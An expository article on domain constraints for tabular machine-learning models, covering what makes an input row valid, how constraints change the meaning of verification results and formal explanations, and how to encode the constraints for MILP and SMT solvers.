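# Domain constraints on the inputs of tabular models in verification and adversarial testing

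## What makes a row of data a valid input

A tabular model is a machine-learning model that takes one row of a table as input and returns a score or a class. Lenders use such models to judge loan applications, hospitals to estimate which intensive care patients will survive, and security teams to detect traffic from infected machines. The columns hold different kinds of values, such as sums of money, counts, categories and yes/no flags, and many depend on each other. Most combinations of values that fit the columns therefore do not describe any loan, patient or connection that could exist.

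A domain constraint is a rule that every valid input row must satisfy, and the valid domain is the set of all rows that satisfy every constraint. These constraints matter because verifiers and adversarial searches can report failures on rows that could not occur in real data. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a model for a whole set of inputs, and an adversarial search looks for a small change to an input that flips the model's decision.

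### From a real object to a row

The models that lenders and virus scanners use take in rows of numbers that other software has computed from loan applications or files. The applications and files belong to the problem space, and the rows belong to the feature space. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) uses a dataset of phishing links whose columns give the length of a web address, how often strings such as "www" and "&" occur in it, and facts from outside services, such as whether the domain appears in DNS records (the internet's directory of names). To change such a row, someone has to change the address, which can change several columns at once.

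*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark for the robustness of tabular models, describes a loan application system in which the applicant controls some columns and internal software computes others. A monitoring system then checks the row and, if it breaks a constraint, quarantines it and returns a rejection. An attacker therefore gains nothing by submitting an invalid row, even if the model would have scored it wrongly.

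Much of the work on credit uses public loan records from Lending Club, a US lender. The raw table has 151 columns. For the 2021 framework, Simonetto and colleagues dropped columns with values missing in more than 30% of records and columns whose values are unknown at the time of the loan request. After further preparation, they had 47 input columns. Six fields are enough to show how the constraints work: the amount borrowed, the interest rate, the term (36 or 60 months), the monthly instalment, the number of open credit accounts and the total number of accounts.

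The instalment is not a free choice. Once the lender has fixed the amount $L$, the rate $R$ and the term $T$, the instalment $I$ follows:

$$I = \frac{L \cdot R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for fraud and credit-risk models, defines $R$ as the monthly rate and $T$ as the number of months. For a loan of 10,000 dollars at 1% a month over 36 months, $(1.01)^{36}$ is about 1.4308, so the numerator is about 143.08, the denominator is about 0.4308, and the monthly instalment is about 332.14 dollars.

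Now change the instalment to 300 and leave everything else alone. Each value in the row still looks ordinary, and plenty of real borrowers pay 300 dollars a month. But 300 a month goes with a loan of about 9,032 dollars on these terms, or with 10,000 dollars at a rate of about 0.42%. It cannot go with 10,000 dollars at 1% over 36 months, so the row is invalid. (A real record stores the payment to the cent, which means that an automatic check of the formula needs a small tolerance.)

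### Five kinds of constraint

Researchers classify the rules differently. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, list mutability, boundary, type and relation constraints, and count categories as a type. *CaFA* (2025), which presents an attack method for tables, groups value ranges and one-hot rules as structure constraints and keeps relation constraints separate. One-hot encoding represents a category as a group of 0/1 columns, exactly one of which is 1. Listing its rules separately is useful because image-style methods fail most visibly there.

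| Constraint | Credit | Medicine | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | A transaction amount is positive | Age lies between 0 and 120 | A TCP or UDP packet has at most 1,500 bytes |
| Type | The number of open accounts is a whole number | Age is in whole years | The number of slashes in a web address is a whole number |
| One-hot encoding | Exactly one of the 36-month and 60-month columns is 1 | Exactly one blood-group column is 1 | Exactly one protocol column is 1 |
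| Relation | Open accounts are at most total accounts | The age group matches the age | The host name is no longer than the whole address |
| Immutability | A borrower cannot edit credit-bureau records | A patient's date of birth stays as it is | Whoever disguises a program cannot alter what the file format fixes |

The age limits come from *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani et al., 2025), a systematic review of 53 studies. The pairing of age with age group comes from *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang et al., 2024).

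Someone has to choose the limits of a range constraint, and limits estimated from data can be too narrow or too wide. For the Lending Club data, Simonetto and colleagues used the smallest and largest values in the training set, which gives 94 bounds for 47 columns. A loan slightly larger than any in the training set then counts as invalid, even though such a loan is possible. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses looser limits. Its lower limit is the observed minimum or the mean minus three standard deviations, whichever is smaller, and its upper limit is the observed maximum or the mean plus three standard deviations, whichever is larger. For an age column with mean 38 and standard deviation 14, this rule would allow an age of −4, even though the same paper gives zero as the natural minimum for age.

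Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, reject a row if any column in a one-hot group holds a value other than 0 or 1, if more than one column is active, or if none is. However, some data pipelines drop one column of each group as redundant, which makes an all-zero group valid. For example, if the 60-month column is dropped, a 60-month loan has a 0 in the 36-month column. Silva and colleagues acknowledge this but still treat all-zero groups as invalid, because an attack method cannot distinguish the two cases. A tester therefore needs to know which encoding the table uses before applying the rule.

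Relation constraints vary most from one table to another. Some are linear inequalities, like the one on open and total accounts. The instalment formula is non-linear. Others have an if-then form: if "http" occurs in a web address, the address contains at least one slash. The size of a table says little about how many relations it has. Simonetto and colleagues list 360 constraints for a botnet dataset with 756 columns and only 7 for a malware dataset with 24,222, though most of the malware columns take part in each of the 7. (For the Lending Club data the benchmark's summary table gives 28 features and 9 constraints where its appendix gives 47 and 10. The 28 is probably the count before one-hot encoding.)

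Only a rule without exceptions can serve as a domain constraint, but it is easy to mistake a tendency for a rule. Dyrmishi et al. put "logical or statistical dependencies" under one heading. Their example of total debt as the sum of mortgage debt and credit-card debt is a definition, so no correct record can break it. Their other example, that a loan should not exceed some percentage of income, is a lender's policy. An application can break it, though the lender will turn it down. He et al. add that income should stay consistent with age and education, which is a correlation. A 20-year-old with a very high income is rare but possible.

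Range, type, one-hot and relation constraints can each be checked on a single row, but checking immutability requires the row before and after a change. Which columns are immutable depends on who makes the change. According to Zeng and colleagues, a borrower can influence the loan amount, stated income, purpose and term, but cannot edit a credit bureau's records. A dishonest employee of the lender would be able to change a different set of columns. Testers record the columns that an attack may change in a mutability mask.

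The mask and the relations interact, and together they can be too restrictive. Suppose a mask froze both the rate and the instalment because the lender sets them. Under the formula, the borrower from the example could then make only one change to the loan, to about 14,930 dollars over 60 months, which costs the same 332.14 dollars a month. A sensible mask lets the instalment change with the amount. Some features can change in only one direction. In the botnet data, an attacker can add connections but cannot reduce their number, so checking this rule requires comparing the modified row with the original.

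### Valid rows and typical rows

A row is valid if it breaks no rule and typical if it resembles the training data, and it can be either one without the other. In the loan example, the row with the 300-dollar instalment is close to thousands of real records but is invalid. A loan of 150 dollars over 60 months, with the instalment that the formula gives and 70 open accounts out of 70, may resemble nothing in the data, yet it contradicts none of the relations above.

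He and colleagues distinguish feasibility from deviation. A value is feasible if it is possible at all, so an age of 200 is infeasible. They measure deviation with the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a changed row has moved from the original, adjusted for how much each column varies and how the columns vary together. Silva and colleagues likewise distinguish invalid rows from rows that have merely moved too far from their starting point to be plausible, and give the latter less weight in the robustness score. The distinction matters for testing because a tester who discards every untypical row also removes the model's mistakes on unusual but real applicants from the results.

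Image models often don't need most of these constraints. Simonetto and colleagues note that, apart from the limit on the size of the change, the only constraint on an image is that each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Such a constraint defines a box, the set of inputs in which each column lies between its own lower and upper bound, with no rule linking columns. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) makes the same contrast: for images it is enough to clip values at the boundary, while tables mix continuous, whole-number and categorical columns with different ranges. Most arrays of pixels in the box look like static, but the box is enough because the tester starts from a real photograph and changes it only slightly, so the result is still a photograph.

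That reasoning fails for the loan record. If the term is fixed at 36 months and the amount, rate and instalment vary, their ranges span a solid block, but the valid rows form only a curved surface inside it. A random step away from a valid row, however small, will almost surely produce an invalid one.

### Notation, queries and counterexamples

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, put these ideas into symbols. Let $Z$ be the problem space and $\varphi: Z \to \mathbb{R}^d$ the mapping that turns an object into a row of $d$ numbers. $\Omega$ is the set of constraints, and $x \models \Omega$ means that the row $x$ satisfies all of them. A classifier $h$ gives each class $c$ a score $h_c(x)$ and picks the class with the highest score. For a row $x$ with correct class $y$, the attacker looks for a list of changes $\delta$, one per column, such that the classifier's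 choice for $x + \delta$ is no longer $y$. With images, the attacker may usually pick any change from

$$\Delta_p = \{\delta \in \mathbb{R}^d : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

where $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change (for $p = 2$, its straight-line length) and $\epsilon$ is the limit. With tables, the changed row must also satisfy the constraints:

$$\Delta_p(x) = \{\delta \in \Delta_p : x + \delta \models \Omega\}$$

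The permitted changes depend on the row. The number of open accounts can increase by one for a borrower with 8 of 20 accounts open, but not for one whose 20 accounts are all open.

The constraints in $\Omega$ are written in a small grammar. It has "and", "or", comparisons, membership in a list of values, the four arithmetic operations, and a term $x_i$ for the original value of column $i$. Constraints can use $x_i$ to compare a changed row with the original. For example, $f_i = x_i$ makes column $i$ immutable, and $f_i \ge x_i$ forbids only a decrease. The grammar has no operation for powers, but it can still express the instalment formula through repeated multiplication because the loan term takes only two values: either the loan term is 36 and the formula holds with 36 factors of $(1+R)$, or the loan term is 60 and it holds with 60 factors.

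By construction, every row that comes from a real object satisfies $\Omega$. But a row can satisfy every rule in $\Omega$ and still correspond to no real object if a rule is missing.

An adversarial example is a slightly changed input that the model gets wrong although it got the original right. This definition assumes that the change leaves the right answer the same, but in tabular data even a tiny, valid change can alter it. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one field differs, but a lender that now refuses the loan may be right to do so.

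Verification means checking whether a property holds for every row in a stated set, for instance whether a model still approves an application for all amounts and instalments within certain limits. A counterexample is a row in that set for which the property fails. Any adversarial example is a counterexample to the claim that small changes to the input leave the decision correct. An adversarial search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists, whereas a sound verifier confirms the property only if it holds for every row in the set.

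People use the phrase "spurious counterexample" for two unrelated things. Suppose the query covers the box with amounts from 9,500 to 10,500 dollars and instalments from 290 to 350, at 1% over 36 months, and the verifier returns the row with an amount of 10,000 dollars and an instalment of 300. If the model actually refuses that row, the row is an invalid counterexample, because the model violates the property there but the row lies outside the valid domain.

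The other possibility is a relaxation artefact. To save time, many verifiers replace the model with a simpler approximation that permits every output the model can produce, plus some that it cannot. An apparent violation may come entirely from those extra outputs. Running the actual model on the returned row exposes the artefact, because the model approves the loan. A tighter approximation can remove the artefact, but not an invalid counterexample, which the exact model also produces. Ruling out invalid counterexamples requires adding the constraints to the query.

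## How the choice of input domain changes what a proof means

Adding constraints to a query leaves the verifier with fewer rows to search. If a property was proved for every row in the larger set, it also holds for every row in the smaller one. A proof that some row has a property may not carry over, because the constraints may exclude that row.

Most verification queries are of the "every" kind. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, calls the condition on the input the precondition and the condition on the output the postcondition. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), a report on a contest between verifiers, writes the property as

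$$\forall x : x \vDash \phi \Rightarrow N(x) \vDash \psi$$

where $N$ is the network, $\phi$ the precondition and $\psi$ the postcondition. The verifier looks for a row that satisfies $\phi$ but whose output breaks $\psi$. If such a row exists, the result is SAT (satisfiable) and the property fails. If none exists, the result is UNSAT and the property holds. Domain constraints belong in $\phi$. For a query over the box, $\phi$ contains only the limits of each column, and for a query over the valid domain it contains all the other constraints as well.

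### Every row and some row

The valid domain lies inside the box, so if every row in the box has a property, every valid row has it too. A counterexample from the box may be invalid, so it does not by itself show that the property fails for a valid row. Similarly, finding a row in the box that has a property does not prove that a valid row has it, because the row found may be one that could never occur.

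| Result over the box | "Every row does X" | "Some row does X" |
|---|---|---|
| The claim holds | It also holds on the valid domain | The witness may be invalid |
| The claim fails | The counterexample may be invalid | It also fails on the valid domain |

A toy credit model takes two whole numbers from 0 to 50, open accounts and total accounts. The score is total accounts minus open accounts plus 3, and the model approves the applicant if the score is at least 0. Over the box, which contains every pair of values in those ranges, the claim that the model approves every row is false, because a row with 50 open accounts and 0 total accounts scores −47. That row is impossible, since an applicant can't have more open accounts than total accounts. If the query includes this constraint, every valid row scores at least 3 and the claim is true.

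The box has 2,601 rows, of which 1,326 are valid. The model refuses 1,128 rows, or 43% of the box, and every one of them is invalid. (It approves the remaining 147 invalid rows because open accounts exceed total accounts by 3 or less.)

Now suppose the lender asks whether the same model can refuse anyone at all, which is a "some" question. A verifier searching the box finds a refusal, the row with 50 open accounts and no accounts in total. But the model refuses no one in the valid domain, so it is useless for screening applicants. Here the box gives false assurance, whereas for the "every" claim it only gave a false alarm. Recourse, a person's ability to change the decision through actions open to them, is also a "some" property, so a search over the box can offer an applicant a way to approval that doesn't exist.

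Some properties combine a claim about every input with a claim that some input exists, for example "every refused applicant has some way to get approved". For these properties, neither a larger nor a smaller domain is the cautious choice. A larger domain makes the property harder to satisfy by adding refused rows that need a way to get approved, but it also makes the property easier to satisfy by adding ways to get approved that no real applicant could use.

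### The case for verifying the whole box

Suppose an applicant has 8 open accounts out of 20, and a clerk swaps the two numbers. The correct record scores 15, while the swapped one scores −9 and is rejected. The proof that the model approves every valid row is still correct, but it does not cover the swapped row, which is invalid because it has more open accounts than total accounts.

The main reason to verify the whole input box is that a model returns a score for any row that fits its columns, even one that breaks the constraints. Such rows can occur when people mistype numbers, or when a software update changes the order of two columns and swaps their values for every applicant. The constraints may also be wrong. If an honest record can break a rule, a proof that assumes the rule does not cover the person it describes.

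In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) argue against verifying properties over all inputs, because the counterexamples often lie outside the data distribution and are therefore of little value. They would prefer to verify only inputs from that distribution, but it is very hard to describe mathematically. Their framework therefore allows a property to include a second neural network, trained for a task such as recognising stop signs or inputs from the data distribution. For tables, explicit constraints can exclude many inputs from outside the distribution, and unlike a network trained to recognise typical data, they exclude only impossible rows.

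The best way to handle malformed records is to check each row before the model scores it and reject any row that breaks a constraint. The proof then covers the deployed model only if the check enforces the same rules as the proof or stricter ones. Formally, this means $G \subseteq V$, where $G$ is the set of rows that pass the check and $V$ is the set of rows the proof covers.

In practice, the set the proof covers and the set the check admits can easily differ. Suppose the lender's credit data arrive with a delay, so the check allows open accounts to exceed total accounts by up to 5. An applicant recorded with 9 open accounts and 5 total accounts then passes the check, scores −1 and gets a refusal that the proof had seemed to rule out. A tolerance of 3 would have been harmless, because the toy model approves every row in which open accounts exceed total accounts by at most 3. It therefore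 makes sense to prove the property over a somewhat larger set than the check admits, where the model allows it. The position of the check also matters, because software that fills in missing values after the check, for instance by replacing a missing total with the average, can turn a row that passed into an invalid one.

A constraint check can also cause an applicant to be refused. In the loan system that *TabularBench* describes, the monitor returns a rejection when a row breaks a constraint, so the applicant with the swapped numbers would still not get the loan, even though the model never scored the row. A lender who wants to claim that every real applicant gets approved has to send such records back for correction.

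For a property that must hold for every input, a tester may as well run the query over the box first. A proof there also covers malformed rows and doesn't depend on any relation constraint. If the proof fails on an invalid row, the tester can add the constraints, but the result then depends on checking inputs against them.

### Vacuous proofs

Constraints that contradict each other leave no valid rows, so any claim about "every valid row" is true whatever the model does. The proof is vacuous, but the verifier returns UNSAT, as it does for a real proof. In the toy example, one engineer might write that open accounts are at most total accounts, while another mixes up the columns and adds that total accounts are fewer than open accounts. The verifier would then prove both that the model approves everyone and that it refuses everyone.

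Verifiers for ordinary software have automatic checks for rules that pass only because no case reaches their final claim. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, the documentation of a tool for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), gives the example of a rule that requires a number to be above 2 and below 1. No number meets both requirements, so the rule always passes. The tool detects this by ignoring the final claim and checking whether any case can reach that point. Such contradictions can be harder to see when each line looks reasonable. In another of Certora's examples, a deposit and a transfer share the same payment setting. The deposit fails if the payment is zero and the transfer fails if it isn't, so no case reaches the final claim.

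Inspecting a finished proof can also show whether it is vacuous. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Dafny's *proof dependencies* (2023) describes a warning for proofs that the verifier completes without using the goal. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025) explains how to get this information from unsatisfiable cores, which are parts of the solver's input that are contradictory by themselves. When a verifier proves a property of a tabular model, its input consists of the constraints, the model and the negation of the property. If a core does not include the negated property, the proof is vacuous.

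For a tabular model, two simple checks catch most of these mistakes. One is to leave out the property and use the solver to look for any row that satisfies both the constraints and the limits of the particular query. Suppose a query covers loans of 9,500 to 10,500 dollars at 1% a month over 36 months, with instalments between 290 and 310 dollars. By the instalment formula, such loans cost between about 315.54 and 348.75 dollars a month, so the query contains no valid row, even though the constraints are consistent in general.

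The other check is to test whether real records satisfy the constraints. This catches constraints that some row satisfies but real rows do not. Suppose the instalment must be a whole number of cents and equal the formula exactly. If the solver may choose any rate, it can find one with enough decimals to meet both conditions, so the constraints are satisfiable. But for a loan of $10,000 at 1% over 36 months, the formula gives about $332.1431, while the lender's record contains 332.14. This loan fails the constraints, as would almost every other real loan, so a proof under them would cover hardly any real loans.

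Both checks can still miss a problem when the property compares two rows. Xie and colleagues define fairness as giving the same output for any two inputs that differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) use a census dataset called Adult, which has a relationship column with values such as "husband" and "wife". One of their example rules is that a married woman has the value "wife". Changing only the sex of a married man therefore produces an invalid row, because the relationship column still contains "husband". No valid pair exists for him, so the fairness property holds for him even if the model depends heavily on sex. The tester has to use the solver to look for a valid pair, and probably has to let the relationship column change together with sex.

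### Explanations under constraints

The choice of domain also affects explanations of single decisions. An abductive explanation is a set of feature values, taken from the row in question, that is sufficient for the decision whatever the other columns contain, and from which no value can be dropped. For a row $v$ with decision $c$, a set of columns $\mathcal{X}$ must satisfy

$$\forall x : \bigwedge_{i \in \mathcal{X}} (x_i = v_i) \rightarrow [\varphi(x) \rightarrow \tau(x) = c]$$

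where $\tau$ is the classifier and $\varphi(x)$ means that $x$ satisfies the constraints. Without constraints, $\varphi$ drops out and the statement covers every combination of values. Either way it is an "every" property, so an explanation is a small proof. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites three works that add domain constraints to such explanations: one by Gorji and Rubin, one by Yu and colleagues, and one by Cooper and Amgoud.

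*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) gives a medical example in which doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together. Suppose a model flags patients who take A and not B. If all combinations count, the explanation has to be "takes A and does not take B", because the model would not flag a patient who took both. Under the constraint, no patient takes both, so "takes A" is enough. In the toy credit model, explaining the approval of an applicant with 8 open accounts out of 20 requires both numbers over the box but neither on the valid domain, where the model approves everyone.

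Gorji and Rubin treat the model as undefined on invalid rows. They prove that every explanation computed without the constraints contains one computed with them, so the constraints never lengthen the shortest explanation and sometimes shorten it. Existing tools can compute the explanations if "the model outputs yes" is replaced with "if the row is valid, the model outputs yes". Using "the row is valid and the model outputs yes" instead would count invalid rows as "no" outputs. An explanation would then have to contain enough values to guarantee that the row is valid, which gives the longest explanations of all.

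Gorji and Rubin's study of head injuries shows how much constraints can change an explanation. They trained a decision tree on data from 6,945 patients to predict whether a patient would have a favourable outcome. For one patient, the path through the tree consists of five conditions. Without the one-hot constraints, four are sufficient to guarantee the prediction: the patient is not in age group 6, is not in age group 7, and has certain values for motor response and pupils. With the constraints, "age group 1" can replace the two exclusions, because a patient in group 1 cannot be in another group, which leaves three conditions. The explanation with four conditions remains correct under the constraints and applies to more patients, so Gorji and Rubin return both. Counting invalid rows as refusals instead gives an explanation that lists the value of every one-hot column. Constraints can also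 increase the number of explanations. For one position in tic-tac-toe, there were 8 without constraints, 11 with the rule that a square cannot hold two marks, and 46 with the rules of play.

The reduction takes linear time for logical formulas and polynomial time for ordered binary decision diagrams, the graphs that Gorji and Rubin use to represent models. Turning a model into such a graph is harder, and Yu and colleagues note that the graphs tend to grow very rapidly with the number of features. Yu and colleagues instead gave the formula to a solver, which let them explain decision lists, boosted trees and small neural networks with binary weights.

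They also study contrastive explanations, which answer "why not the other decision?". A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of columns that can change the decision if their values are free to vary. This is a "some" property, so leaving out the constraints can produce a false witness. Their example is a model that predicts a high income for anyone who is married and a low income for an unmarried man. It predicts a low income for a separated man whose relationship value is "not in family". Without constraints, the explanation is his marital status alone, since changing it to "married" changes the prediction. But the new row describes a married man who is not a husband. With the constraints, both marital status and relationship have to change. (The rule they use to exclude the row says that every man outside a family is separated, which is plainly too strong. The narrower rule that a married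 man is a husband also excludes it.)

In general, fixing some columns guarantees the decision exactly when freeing all the others cannot change it. Constraints remove rows that could have changed the decision, so fewer fixed values are needed for a "why" explanation and more free columns for a "why not" explanation. Yu and colleagues extracted rules from the data and measured the smallest explanations with and without them. For boosted trees, the average sizes were:

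| Dataset | "Why", no rules | "Why", with rules | "Why not", no rules | "Why not", with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Compas | 3.91 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Lending | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Recidivism | 6.04 | 4.04 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

In the unconstrained analysis of the lending data, changing a single column always appears to be enough to reverse a decision. When the inputs must satisfy the domain constraints, it takes changes to about two columns on average.

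The rules also changed the results for heuristic explanation methods, which do not guarantee correct explanations. For boosted trees, the share of correct explanations rose from 13.85% to 73% for Anchor and from 72.89% to 93.75% for SHAP. Some of the rows that had refuted these explanations broke a rule.

These figures depend on the rules being accurate. Each rule held for about 99% of the test data on average, but there were nearly 2,000 rules per dataset, so the share of real rows that break at least one could be well above 1%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from excluding real people. Yu and colleagues partly address this with a procedure that removes the rules one at a time, checks whether the explanation still holds, and keeps only the rules it depends on. A person can then judge whether those rules are true. The same procedure would work for any proof that uses constraints.

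Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, object that excluding invalid rows is not enough. Suppose a model outputs "yes" for anyone who is a woman or is pregnant. For a pregnant woman, both "woman" and "pregnant" are abductive explanations, but the second is superfluous because everyone who is pregnant in this example is a woman. The number of superfluous explanations can grow exponentially. For example, suppose a table has 11 yes/no columns, the last is "yes" exactly when at least 5 of the other 10 are, and the model uses only the last column. For a row of all "yes" values, any 5 of the first 10 columns are sufficient under the constraint. This gives 252 superfluous explanations in addition to the one that names the last column.

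They solve this by comparing coverage, the set of valid rows to which an explanation applies. They discard an explanation if another sufficient one covers all the same valid rows and more. In the example with 11 columns, only the last column remains.

Comparing coverage makes the computation harder. Without constraints, testing whether a set of values is sufficient is co-NP-complete, roughly as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Adding constraints to that test need not make it much slower. Yu and colleagues averaged 80 milliseconds per "why" explanation for boosted trees without rules and 82 with them. Testing whether a sufficient set has the required coverage, however, is complete for $\Pi_2^P$, a class that computer scientists believe to be harder still. A typical problem in this class is to decide whether, for every setting of one group of variables, some setting of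 another group makes a formula true.

Cooper and Amgoud consider explanations that need to hold only for the rows in a dataset. With $m$ rows and $n$ columns, testing whether a set of values is sufficient takes time proportional to $mn$, and even the versions that compare coverage take polynomial time. This in effect treats the dataset as the whole valid domain, so the explanations can contradict each other outside it. If a dataset of animals contains mice and eagles but no platypus, "it milks its young" can explain why a mouse is a mammal and "it lays eggs" why an eagle is not. These explanations conflict for a platypus, which does both.

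## Writing the constraints for a solver

A verifier searches for a counterexample, so its input has to describe a row that satisfies the domain constraints, the model's calculation on that row, and a result that breaks the property. Two kinds of solver can handle all three together. A MILP (mixed-integer linear programming) solver accepts linear equations and inequalities and can restrict some variables to whole numbers. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver accepts statements about numbers joined by "and", "or" and "not". MILP is stricter. *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* (2022) explains that both the input set and the negation of the property have to be linear constraints.

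### The basic encodings

Most domain constraints take one line in either language. In the table, $L$ is the loan amount, $R$ the monthly rate, $a$ the number of open accounts, and $t_{36}$ the 0/1 column for a 36-month term. The cap on 36-month loans is invented.

| Rule | MILP | SMT |
|---|---|---|
| The amount lies between 1,000 and 40,000 dollars | $1000 \le L \le 40000$ | The same |
| Open accounts are a whole number | Integer variable $a$ | Integer variable $a$ |
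| Exactly one of three categories applies | $x_1+x_2+x_3=1$, each 0 or 1 | The same |
| The same, with the third column dropped | $x_1+x_2\le 1$, each 0 or 1 | The same |
| Every husband is married | $h \le m$, each 0 or 1 | $h=1 \Rightarrow m=1$ |
| A 36-month loan is at most 25,000 dollars | $L \le 25000 + 15000\,(1-t_{36})$ | $t_{36}=1 \Rightarrow L\le 25000$ |
| The rate stays as it was | $R = R_0$ | The same |

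The two one-hot rules are easy to confuse. If the pipeline dropped a column and the tester still writes "equal to 1", the query excludes everyone in the dropped category, so a proof does not cover them. Writing "at most 1" for a complete group also allows rows with all zeros in that group. This can produce an invalid counterexample, but a proof still holds for every valid row.

The inequality $h \le m$ encodes "if $h$ then $m$" because $h = 1$ forces $m = 1$, while $h = 0$ leaves $m$ free. A rule with two conditions, "if $a$ and $b$ then $c$", becomes $a + b - 1 \le c$.

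The conditional bound uses big-M, a constant large enough to switch off an inequality. When $t_{36}$ is 1, the added term vanishes and the cap applies. When $t_{36}$ is 0, the limit rises to 40,000, which every loan satisfies. A constant of 5,000 would be too small, because it would exclude 60-month loans above 30,000 dollars from the proof. A huge constant causes numerical trouble, because MILP solvers typically accept a 0/1 variable that is within about 0.00001 of a whole number. With a constant of one billion, $t_{36} = 0.99999$ counts as 1 but still raises the cap by 10,000 dollars.

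If the one-hot group is complete, the tester can avoid the constant by giving each category its own limit: $L \le 25000\,t_{36} + 40000\,t_{60}$. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) does the same for the pieces of an activation function, multiplying each piece's lower and upper limits by that piece's 0/1 variable.

To freeze a category, the query has to fix every column in its one-hot group.

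Some models also turn numbers into groups of 0/1 columns. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses a thermometer encoding, in which each column is 1 if the number has passed that column's threshold, and the thresholds increase from left to right. With five thresholds, 11100 is a valid code, but 10100 is not, since no number passes the third threshold without passing the second. The rule can be written as a chain of implications, in which a 1 in any column after the first requires a 1 in the column before it. In queries that compare two inputs, the paper imposes this rule and the one-hot rule for categories on both inputs.

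Any query about a pair of rows has to apply the domain constraints to both rows. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) joins two copies of a network that share all input columns except the protected ones, such as sex, and searches for a pair of rows that receive different decisions. The two rows also have to differ in at least one protected column.

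The PyFair tool runs the network on one input, records the conditions that determined the input's path through the calculation, and uses an SMT solver to search for an input that follows a different path and satisfies the domain constraints. In the paper's small example, PyFair starts from the row (0, 5), whose first column is protected, and finds that changing the row to (6, 5) changes the decision. If the protected column had been a 0/1 flag, the domain constraints would have excluded the 6.

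PyFair can prove that no such pair exists only if the encoding of the network and the domain is exact and the search covers every path. Huang and colleagues count a timeout as inconclusive. The encoding can often be exact even if the network ends in a sigmoid, which linear arithmetic cannot express. The sigmoid's output is at least 0.5 if and only if its input is at least 0, so a query about the decision can use the sigmoid's input instead of its output.

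### The units the model reads

Many pipelines standardise each column before the model reads it, by subtracting the column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The constraints then have to account for the scaling. Suppose open accounts have mean 11 and standard deviation 5, and total accounts have mean 25 and standard deviation 12. If $s_o$ and $s_t$ are the standardised values, the rule that open accounts are at most total accounts becomes

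$$5 s_o + 11 \le 12 s_t + 25$$

Writing $s_o \le s_t$ instead would exclude real applicants. An applicant with 15 open accounts out of 20 has $s_o = 0.8$ and $s_t \approx -0.42$, so a proof under that constraint would not cover them.

The simplest way to avoid mistakes with standardised inputs is to keep the original columns as the solver's variables, write every rule in terms of them, and add one equation per column that computes the standardised value. Counts can then be declared as integers, which would not work on the standardised scale, where a count with a standard deviation of 5 moves in steps of 1/5. Logarithms are harder to handle. If the model reads the logarithm of income, a limit on income still converts to a limit on the logarithm, but a linear relation between income and debt is no longer linear in the model's units.

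### Why a category must be 0 or 1

Take a model that scores three categories with weights 2, 1 and −3:

$$f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 - 3x_3$$

The box allows each column to take any value between 0 and 1, so the highest score is 3, at (1, 1, 0). That row is invalid because it belongs to two categories at once. The three valid rows score 2, 1 and −3. They all satisfy the property that no score exceeds 2.5, but a verifier that searches the box returns (1, 1, 0) as a counterexample.

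Adding $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 1$ fixes this example even if the columns can still take fractional values. The score of a mixture of categories is then a weighted average of 2, 1 and −3, which cannot exceed 2. From this example, a tester might conclude that the 0/1 requirement, which makes the problem harder to solve, is unnecessary.

For a neural network it is necessary. Most networks in the verification literature use the ReLU function, $\max(0, v)$, which replaces negative values with zero. One ReLU is enough to compute the smaller of two inputs:

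$$\min(x_1,x_2) = x_1 - \max(0,\ x_1-x_2)$$

In every valid row, at least one of the first two columns is 0, so the output is 0. The columns of (0.5, 0.5, 0) also sum to 1, but the output there is 0.5. A solver checking whether the output can exceed 0.25 will therefore return an invalid row, such as this one, which is half one category and half another.

Fractions also appear inside the usual MILP encoding of the network, where they cause a different error. Suppose a ReLU receives a value $v$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. A 0/1 variable $z$ records whether it is active, and its output $y$ satisfies

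$$y \ge v,\qquad y\ge 0,\qquad y \le v - l(1-z),\qquad y\le u z$$

With $z = 1$ these inequalities force $y = v$, and with $z = 0$ they force $y = 0$. MILP solvers begin by letting $z$ take fractions because this relaxed problem is much easier to solve. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives the example $v = x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$. At the input (1, 0), $v$ is −0.5 and the ReLU returns 0, but $z = 0.5$ allows $y = 0.25$. This value is an artefact of the relaxation and disappears when the solver sets $z$ to 0 or 1. In contrast, the network in the earlier example really does return 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5, 0), so a more exact encoding of the network would not rule out fractions in the input columns.

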